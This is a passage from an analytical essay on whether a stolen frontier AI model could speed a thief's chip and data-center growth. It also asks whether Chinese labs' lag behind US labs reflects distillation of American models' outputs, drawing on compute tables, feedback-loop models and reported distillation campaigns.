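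| Middle | ×1.9 | Institute for Progress forecast for 2027, from ServerNews | 4% |
| High | ×2.8 | Chinese industry ministry, year to June 2026, from ServerNews | 12% |

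## Could a stolen model speed up chip supply and data-center construction?

The three growth rates above assume that a stolen model does not improve the thief's chip factories or data centers. If the thief used the model to improve them and the thief's compute then grew faster year after year, the third premise of the level-effect argument would be false.

### What counts as speeding up chip supply?

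Suppose a country's stock of AI compute doubles every year. A stolen model could write software that doubles the work each chip does. It could help factories make twice as many chips each year as they otherwise would have. Or it could make the stock grow 2.5-fold a year instead of doubling. For each case, the table shows the country's usable compute as a multiple of what it would have had without the theft.

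| Years since the change | Chips do twice the work | Factories make twice as many chips | Compute grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ×2 | ×1 | ×1 |
| 1 | ×2 | ×1.5 | ×1.25 |
| 3 | ×2 | ×1.88 | ×1.95 |
| 5 | ×2 | ×1.97 | ×3.1 |
| 10 | ×2 | ×2 | ×9.3 |

Only the last column shows a growth effect. Doubling factory output speeds up growth for a few years, as new chips come to outnumber old ones, but the gain levels off at a factor of two.

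Faster compute growth also speeds up the search for better methods, but methods take time to catch up. With λ and β both at 0.5, the country would have 5.7 times the effective compute after five years and would pass nine times about a year later. If λ/β is 1 and methods kept pace with compute from the start, it would have about nine times the effective compute after five years (3.05²).

A rise in output does even less for a country whose factories are not expanding. In the earlier example, a country with 4.6 million H100-equivalents added a million a year, so its stock grew by 22 percent in the first year. If a stolen model doubled output to two million a year, the stock would grow by 43 percent in the first year, but by only 30 percent in the second and 19 percent in the fourth, which is less than the original 22 percent.

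One-time gains can also arrive in sequence, for instance from better programs this year and better factories two years later. Compute would then grow faster for as long as new gains kept coming. In a short race, that could matter as much as a permanent increase in the growth rate.

### Faster programs for the chips a thief already has

The quickest gains come from kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's basic operations on a chip. The best public evidence comes from Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom to run AI models. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written kernels for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. The whole model gains less, because the other parts still run at their old speed. If the selected parts take up half of the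 running time, making them 1.8 times as fast makes the whole model only 1.3 times as fast.

OpenAI's team also used AI to get three models running well on the chip within two months, though it had not originally planned to support them. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) report in *OpenAI Jalapeño* that output at some settings more than doubled in less than two weeks. They watched the tests in OpenAI's lab, but OpenAI supplied the figures.

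Because Huawei's software is less mature, a thief with Huawei chips may have more to gain from better kernels than American labs do. The largest benefit might be reliability. If the stolen model fixed the kind of faults that made DeepSeek's training run on Ascend chips fail, the thief could use chips that now only run models to train them too. But OpenAI designed Jalapeño to be easy for AI to program, so the results may not carry over to Huawei's chips.

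Better kernels give a thief only a one-time gain, because kernel efficiency has an upper limit. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if kernels run at 50 percent efficiency, no improvement can more than double it. The gain arrives within weeks or months and requires no new machines or materials.

### Designing a chip in nine months

OpenAI says its Jalapeño inference chip took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* puts the usual time at a year and a half to two years. OpenAI credits its models with part of the speed, but Tom's Hardware notes that Broadcom also reuses circuits from earlier chips.

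According to Shan and colleagues, OpenAI says that AI also cut the area of two main types of circuit by 8 and 10 percent, which leaves room for more computing power on each chip.

The nine months are only a small part of the project. The timeline below combines dates from Shan and colleagues with OpenAI's announcements.

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team and working on the design |
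| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About May 2026 | Engineers start testing the first chips |
| End of 2026 | OpenAI plans to start using the chip |
| 2027 | Production increases gradually, with most of the output late in the year |

The first tests came about six months after tape-out, and large-scale production comes roughly two years after tape-out. If design normally takes 18 months and production another 24, halving the design time shortens the project from 42 months to 33, and eliminating it would still leave 24.

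Faster design could still raise the growth rate of compute if new chip generations arrived more often and each brought as large an improvement as before. Generations can overlap, and OpenAI is already developing two successors to Jalapeño. But part of each generation's improvement comes from packing more transistors onto each chip, and a Chinese designer depends on SMIC for that, however fast its AI can design chips.

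To design chips with a stolen model, the thief also needs data and existing designs. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese industry analysis, reports that AI is cutting the chip design cycle from 18–24 months to less than a year. But it identifies access to data and existing designs as the main barrier, because most real chip designs stay inside the companies that made them. Huawei has its own designs to give a stolen model, but a state without a chip industry does not.

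*The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (Downing, 2026) describes AI agents from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, the main suppliers of these tools, that still depend on the companies' conventional design software. A thief would also need that software or its own equivalent.

### Better yields and better machines

Factories can raise output without new machines by spoiling fewer chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, about 35 percent of the Ascend 950's silicon dies would work. Raising that to 70 percent would double output, and even perfect production would raise it only 2.9-fold. Better process control therefore gives a one-time increase in output rather than a lasting increase in its growth rate.

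AI can search production data for the causes of defects and choose which settings to try next, but the factory still has to process wafers and measure the results. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, notes that an AI system can run and test almost every stage of software development digitally, whereas chips and drugs depend on a crucial physical step that AI cannot repeat at the speed of a computer. A better model can reduce the number of trials a factory needs, but each trial still takes as long as the physical process requires.

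Machines for printing circuits are even harder. A stolen model would have the engineers' experience that Lohn describes only if someone had written it down and the developer had trained the model on that text. Otherwise, the thief's engineers would have to rediscover it with the model's help, by building prototypes and testing them on wafers.

Success with chipmaking machines would matter more than success in any other part of chip production, because the supply of machines limits how many factories China can build. But if SMIC closed its twofold gap with TSMC in transistor density, its chips would improve only once. For compute to keep growing faster, Chinese companies would have to keep improving the machines or keep increasing the number they build each year.

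Suppose better kernels and better yields each eventually gave China 1.5 times as much usable compute, or 2.25 times together. In the earlier middle case, China's compute grows 1.9-fold a year and the world's grows 2.6-fold, so China falls behind by a factor of about 1.37 each year. The two gains together would offset about two and a half years of falling behind. To keep from falling further behind permanently, China would need an additional 1.37-fold gain every year.

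### Permits, power and construction

A model can plan a site, schedule contractors and draft permit applications, but it cannot make officials approve them or factories deliver transformers sooner. Shan and colleagues report that power for data centers constrains OpenAI more than money or floor space does. Connecting a data center to the grid often takes longer than building it or getting chips delivered, so some companies install gas turbines on site instead.

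Lead times also grow with project size. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each tenfold increase in scale significantly lengthens the time from the start of a project to a finished product. Investors want returns from one expansion before they pay for the next. Using AI for planning could shorten some of these delays, but this would help China less than the United States, because chips limit China much more than buildings and power do.

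Robots could eventually do the construction and factory work. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up?* that even if robots became capable of most manual work overnight, existing factories and workers would still have to build each one from physical parts. A thief can copy robot-control software as easily as it can copy a language model, but it has to manufacture the robots.

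### Income that buys more chips

A model can also increase compute by earning money, even if it gives no technical help. OpenAI (2026) says that in its own business, better infrastructure leads to better models and products, which bring in revenue to invest in more infrastructure.

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for when this loop, together with the software loop, would make AI progress accelerate by itself. In simplified notation, it is

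p·q/β + y·(u + d) + q·y·x/β > 1

Each letter other than β gives the percentage effect of a 1 percent increase in something:

- q: the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability
- p: the effect of capability on yearly improvements in algorithms
- y: the effect of capability on income
- u and d: the effects of training compute and of data on capability
- x: the combined effect of experimental and inference compute on yearly improvements in algorithms

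The first term is the software loop described earlier. In the second, a more capable model earns income that pays for training compute and data, which make the next model more capable. In the third, the income pays for research compute, which leads to better methods. Income can mean a country's output or one company's revenue.

Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the first term, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. By their figures, that term is 0.6 or less. The other terms contain five quantities that researchers would still have to estimate.

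A rough estimate of the threshold measures capability by effective compute, so q and u are both 1, and ignores data. It also assumes that the first term is 0.6, and that x/β is 0.5 because compute accounts for half of research effort. The condition becomes 0.6 + 1.5y > 1, so y must be above about 0.27. If a lab's income tripled in a year when its effective compute grew 15-fold, and better models caused all of the increase, y would be about 0.41. A successful lab could therefore pass the threshold if it could buy as many chips as it wanted at a steady price.

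It can do that only while it is small compared with the chip market. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic may become too large for this within a few years.

A Chinese thief would reach that limit much sooner. The condition assumes that investment in compute rises in proportion to income. With export controls and a shortage of memory chips, more money mostly raises the price of the chips China can already get. If 1 percent more income led to only 0.2 percent more investment in compute, the condition would be 0.6 + 0.3y > 1, and y would have to exceed 1.3. The thief might also hesitate to sell access to a stolen model, because customers could recognize it.

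### When software and chips improve each other

Researchers at Forethought distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves AI software. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, and in the chip-production loop, AI and robots make more of them. The loops can strengthen one another, so progress might accelerate even if no loop could sustain acceleration alone.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this as a network of research sectors. Discoveries in one sector make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two kinds of feedback together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

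The test uses a grid with one number for each pair of sectors. Each number is the percentage by which yearly progress in one sector rises when the level of another rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates by itself if the grid's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1. The grid below has two parts and uses invented numbers.

| A 1 percent increase in | Effect on yearly software progress | Effect on yearly additions to compute |
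|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Compute | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Neither part can sustain an acceleration alone, because each part's effect on itself is 0.6, which is 0.4 short of 1. Under the eigenvalue test, the two parts can sustain one together only if the product of their effects on each other exceeds the product of their shortfalls. The first product is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and the second is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so growth does not sustain its own acceleration. If software's effect on additions to compute rose from 0.2 to 0.4, the first product would be 0.20 and growth would become explosive.

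The third premise of the level-effect argument amounts to setting that 0.2 to zero. Suppose it was zero before the theft, because the thief's own AI was useless to chip engineers, and government investment kept compute growing. Even without an explosion, raising the effect to 0.2 would make compute's long-run growth rate 2.7 times as high on a logarithmic scale, and raising it to 0.1 would make it about 1.5 times as high. A fairly weak link from software to chip supply could therefore produce a large growth effect, if the link lasted and the thief would not soon have had similar AI anyway.

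Nobody has measured how much a stolen model would speed up a thief's compute growth. The channels described above suggest that it would help a lot with kernels, though those gains would soon reach a ceiling, and less with factories.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. In it, fully automating software research and automating only 5 percent of work in other sectors led to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as AI kept taking over new tasks quickly enough. The result supports the view that hardware research needs little automation to make a difference. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research from the start, and six years is a long time in a race where the leader may gain several months on the thief each year.

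### Are these loops too slow to matter in a race?

Jalapeño shows how slow the loops are now. OpenAI had frontier models, a skilled team, plenty of money and access to TSMC's factories, and still took about three years to go from the first hires to large-scale production. A thief would probably have worse factories and an older model than the victim.

The case for faster loops rests on future AI. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) considers AI that can do any work a person can, at a competitive cost, and can therefore control robots. It uses US government data on what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Today, a new factory is of little use without workers to staff it, but an automated economy could build its own workers and put most of its output into further growth.

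Assuming no new technology, Binder finds that physical output could double about once a year, or in well under two years if he allows for construction time. A robot that costs $30,000 and does the work of a $30-an-hour employee around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total output to take several years to double, because there are few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. He expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two. Binder also says current AI systems are not close to the kind of AI he has in mind, so stealing one would not start this growth.

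*The industrial explosion* predicts that AI will first tell human workers what to do and how to do it, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would later build more robots, doubling in number about once a year. The first stage matters most to a thief who wants quick gains, because it uses existing workers and factories. China has many of both, though its chip factories would still be short of the machines it cannot buy.

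The world's stock of AI chips already grows 2.6-fold a year, faster than Binder's automated economy. It can grow this fast because chips are taking a growing share of investment, but that share cannot grow forever. Rapid industrial growth would therefore do more to sustain the leader's current rate of compute growth than to raise it.

If a thief's compute was growing slowly, the same industrial growth would speed it up. In the earlier low case, China's compute grows 1.4-fold a year. If an industrial boom raised that to twofold, after three years China would have 2.9 times as much compute as it would have otherwise.

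The country that leads in AI would not necessarily be the first to build an automated industry. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to advanced AI but win the race to automate industry. Binder argues that if one country restricts robots, others will build them and gain a much larger industrial base. A state that stole advanced AI and quickly put it into factories could then outproduce the country that developed it.

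Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the output. If a theft let a country begin its industrial boom two years early, it would eventually have this fourfold gain over what it would otherwise have produced at the same date, but its long-run growth rate would be the same as if it had started later with its own AI.

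## What happened when labs with less compute gained frontier capabilities by other routes?

There is no public case of a state automating its AI research with stolen weights, so nobody can check directly whether such a theft would give only a one-time gain. The nearest evidence comes from Chinese labs, which have stayed within months of the American frontier with far less compute, partly by training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. A lab gains less from distillation than from stealing the weights, and gains it later, because it gets only samples of the model's answers and still has to train its own model on them. But it can distill each new model that comes out, while someone who breaks in to copy weights may get only one chance.

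### Three ways to make up for missing compute

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay considers three ways to offset such a gap: finding better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of their models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller lab more than the larger one, because a tenfold gap remains tenfold if both labs halve their compute needs.

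Epoch AI doubts that labs with less compute innovate faster. A shortage of chips pushes them to take risks on methods that save compute, but testing new methods also takes compute. The larger labs also pay better, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI.

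Copying can be quick. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, using about half the compute. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 within months of OpenAI's o1, with perhaps a tenth of the training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. But even a lab that learned a new method on the day of its release would need about three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would keep improving their models in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they have not learned everything they need by copying. The leaders can also copy from smaller labs, especially those that publish their models.

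Epoch AI finds distillation the most promising of the three. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The table shows their scores on competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and PhD-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
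| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH. Epoch AI is wary of relying on either result because the two differ so much. Evidence on broader abilities is patchier. Olmo 3, a model with public weights, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training data, but distillation was only one of the techniques behind it. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

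If "several-fold" means threefold, distillation would narrow a tenfold gap in effective compute to about 3.3-fold. If the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier estimate, the tenfold gap amounts to about ten months of progress and the 3.3-fold gap to about five. Distillation would then bring a lab about five months closer to the model it learns from.

### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

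In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the labs went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

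MiniMax and Moonshot mainly sought Claude's skills in coding and using software tools. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which produced training data for reasoning models. It also had Claude grade answers against set criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs too. Anthropic competes with these labs, and its post only outlines the evidence against them.

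*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that the exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distill R1. The exchanges provided little computing power, since OpenAI's chips could have processed 400 billion tokens in half an hour in late 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day. The labs therefore gained almost entirely from the content of the answers, and it remains a good approximation to assume that a theft delivers software and no chips.

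CNAS argues that well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to distill American models if it weren't worthwhile, but nobody has measured how much they gained. Testing this directly would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American outputs, which CNAS says would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores alone can't show how much distillation helped. Chinese models come closest to American ones in skills such as coding, which could be because of distillation or because labs with few chips concentrate on what customers pay for.

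When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The old model's outputs could still improve MiniMax's models, but could no longer bring them as close to the frontier.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of the lag use different tests and define catching up differently. The table includes results from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and from the British government's AI Security Institute, whose findings Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, while the leading American ones are closed.

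| Period | Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Chinese and American models, Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Most of 2025 | Open and closed models, hacking skills | 6 to 10 months | Clark |
| January–May 2026 | Open and closed models, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| First half of 2026 | Open and closed models, hacking skills | 4 to 7 months | Clark |
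| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models, nine tests | about 8 months | CAISI |

Epoch AI calculated the seven-month average lag by taking the best Chinese score on each day and counting the time since the best American model was last at that level. It treated scores within one point as equal. The lag therefore grows between Chinese releases and drops when a better Chinese model comes out. It peaked at 14 months because Chinese labs did not pass GPT-4 until May 2024. In mid-December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

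The four-month figure for early 2026 does not mean that the lag had halved, because Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless its score was clearly worse, allowing for statistical error. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the lag was six months. The eight-point gap also suggests a lag of about seven months, since the frontier was gaining about 14 points a year.

Public tests may make open models look better than they are, because labs can train specifically for them. CAISI included two tests whose questions developers had not seen, which may be one reason its figure is higher. SPAR (2026), a small research project, found that the measured gap between the two countries varied almost fivefold depending on the measure.

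Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led some observers to conclude that China no longer lagged behind the US in AI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

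Government testers found Kimi K3 well below the latest American models at hacking, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models produced full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while K3 produced none. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind overall, and at least four. He also called it "somewhat distilled" and noted that a month's lag now represents more progress than it used to.

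K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on October 23 and scored 162 on Epoch AI's index. A reply in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) notes that an American model first exceeded this score on April 23, six months earlier. That gap probably understates the lag slightly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that because labs release models in steps, comparing a model with the next one above it gives too short a lag, and comparing it with the next one below gives too long a lag. scaling01 prefers to compare smooth trend lines.

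In November, Dan Wang put the lag at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Wang gives his range in passing and Ahmed describes a risk, so neither figure is good evidence that the lag had already grown. Across all these estimates, the lag since mid-2024 has mostly been between four and ten months, with no clear trend.

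### Why has the lag stayed so steady?

If Chinese labs had received a single large gain from American models, the lag should have shrunk and then grown again as the gain faded. In the earlier example, a thief that stops stealing falls four months further behind each year. At that rate, the lag would have grown by ten months from May 2024 to November 2026. A one-time gain therefore fits the record poorly, unless Chinese compute grew about as fast as American compute.

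The lag may have held steady because the compute gap did, as Epoch AI guessed with low confidence in April. Two actors whose effective compute grows at the same rate stay the same number of months apart, and China's share of the world's AI compute was still about a tenth in October.

But equal growth does not explain why the lag is so short. If a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute did all its own research, then with λ/β at 1 its methods would in the long run be a tenth as efficient as the leader's, so the gap in effective compute would be 100-fold. At 15-fold growth a year, that is a lag of 20 months. Even with all the leader's methods, the lab would lag by ten months. On these figures, Chinese labs must have kept learning from American ones through publications, hiring, distillation or some other route.

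The result depends on the size of the compute gap. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the US has 9 times as much compute as China, but that one leading US lab has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. With a 3.5-fold gap, the predicted lag is 11 months if no methods are copied and five to six months if all methods are shared, so distillation would need to account for less of the Chinese labs' progress.

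Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used only 45 percent more training compute than DeepSeek's R1 update of May 2025, yet it scored six points higher on the index. The frontier gained about that much from April to December 2025. Under the earlier estimate that a 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds 6.5 points, the extra training compute explains only 2.4 of the six points. Better methods or data must explain most of the rest, but we can't tell from the scores whether Moonshot found them itself or took them from American models.

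### Copying every new model

The lag could also have stayed steady because the transfers never stopped. Suppose that without transfers a lab falls two months further behind every six months, as in the earlier example, but that every six months it also distills the leader's newest model and closes a quarter of the gap. If it is eight months behind before a transfer, it is six months behind afterward and eight months behind again by the next one. The lag stays between six and eight months as long as the transfers continue.

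More generally, if each transfer closes a share f of the gap and the lab loses Δ months between transfers, its lag just after a transfer settles at

Δ · (1 − f)/f

If Δ is two months, closing half of the gap at each transfer would leave a lag of two months, and closing a tenth would leave 18 months. In the example, closing a quarter happens to produce the observed average lag of seven months, though this does not show that distillation worked this way. Each transfer would have to contribute only two months of frontier progress, which corresponds to about a 1.6-fold saving in compute, less than the several-fold saving that Epoch AI considers plausible.

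While the transfers continue, the lab's effective compute grows as fast as the leader's, about 11-fold a year in the earlier example, compared with 4.8-fold on its own. On a logarithmic chart, the lab's progress looks like a staircase that rises parallel to the leader's line. Copying doesn't raise the lab's own growth rate, though the chart alone might suggest that it does. Each step is a one-time increase, and the next one depends on the leader's compute and research.

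The difference becomes visible when access ends. A lab that was six months behind after its last transfer would be 10 months behind a year later and 14 months behind after two years. If the lab's compute instead kept pace with the leader's, the lag would grow more slowly and eventually level off. Based on the figures above, it would level off at 11 to 20 months if the lab then did all its own research.

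Labs that copy still need more compute. The smallest distilled version of R1 scored less than half as well as R1 on the science questions, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could match its broad abilities. If the leader's models keep growing and the copier's do not, each transfer will close a smaller share of the gap. To keep the lag constant, the copier may therefore need both repeated transfers and compute that grows as fast as the leader's.

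Distillation also depends on what the leader releases. If American labs kept their best models for internal use, Chinese labs could not distill them. A thief with lasting access to the leader's internal network could still copy the weights of each new model and, given enough chips to run them, stay only weeks behind. But that access would have to survive every improvement in the leader's security. Distillation is easier to sustain because, as CNAS points out, once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model, others can distill that developer's model.

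An AI slowdown in the United States would show how much of China's progress is independent of American labs. The forum post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates homegrown capabilities from those that depend on American chips, models or secrets, and discusses how the gap would change if American labs slowed down. A lab that relied on copying would catch up with the paused leader, perhaps quickly, but would then have nothing new to copy and would advance more slowly, using its own compute and research.

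### What the crackdown could reveal

During 2026, American labs began to share signs of distillation with one another, checked accounts more strictly and worked on making outputs less useful for training. The first reports that these measures were having an effect came in November. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, that month but missed the date. An anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) attributed the delay partly to more effective safeguards. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which is built on an older model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three to four times its size.

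But the transfers continued. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs.

The crackdown also overlaps with the November 19 rule on renting American chips abroad. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. This would lengthen the average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier at release as before, because with yearly releases Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average, up from three.

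If the lag grows in 2027, the cause could be less distillation or fewer chips. The three explanations predict different results when only one factor changes.

| Explanation for the past lag | Distillation ends, chips unchanged | Fewer chips, distillation continues |
|---|---|---|
| One-time gain that is fading | Lag keeps growing at its old rate | Lag grows faster |
| Steady relative compute | Little change | Lag grows |
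| Repeated transfers | Lag starts growing with the next models | Little change until the lab's models become too small |

The two changes will affect some labs more than others. Anthropic traced most of the exchanges to MiniMax, which now runs its M4 model on Huawei chips. Moonshot had far fewer exchanges but relied heavily on rented chips. If MiniMax falls further behind while Moonshot holds its position, repeated transfers would be the better explanation, and compute would be if the reverse happens. The comparison would be stronger if American labs also published how much distillation they still detect, since a lab that found new resellers would not have lost access.

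If distillation mattered most, Chinese models should also lose more ground in coding and tool use, which the campaigns targeted, than in skills the campaigns did not target.

An answer will probably take at least a year. If the lag grew by four months a year, it would grow by only two months in the first half of 2027, or a little over two points on Epoch AI's index. That is within the margin of error of Epoch AI's latest estimate of the gap, which was 7 to 11 points. It is also no larger than the difference between Epoch AI's two definitions of catching up, so testers would have to use the same definition throughout. Ideally, they would also use questions that no lab has seen.
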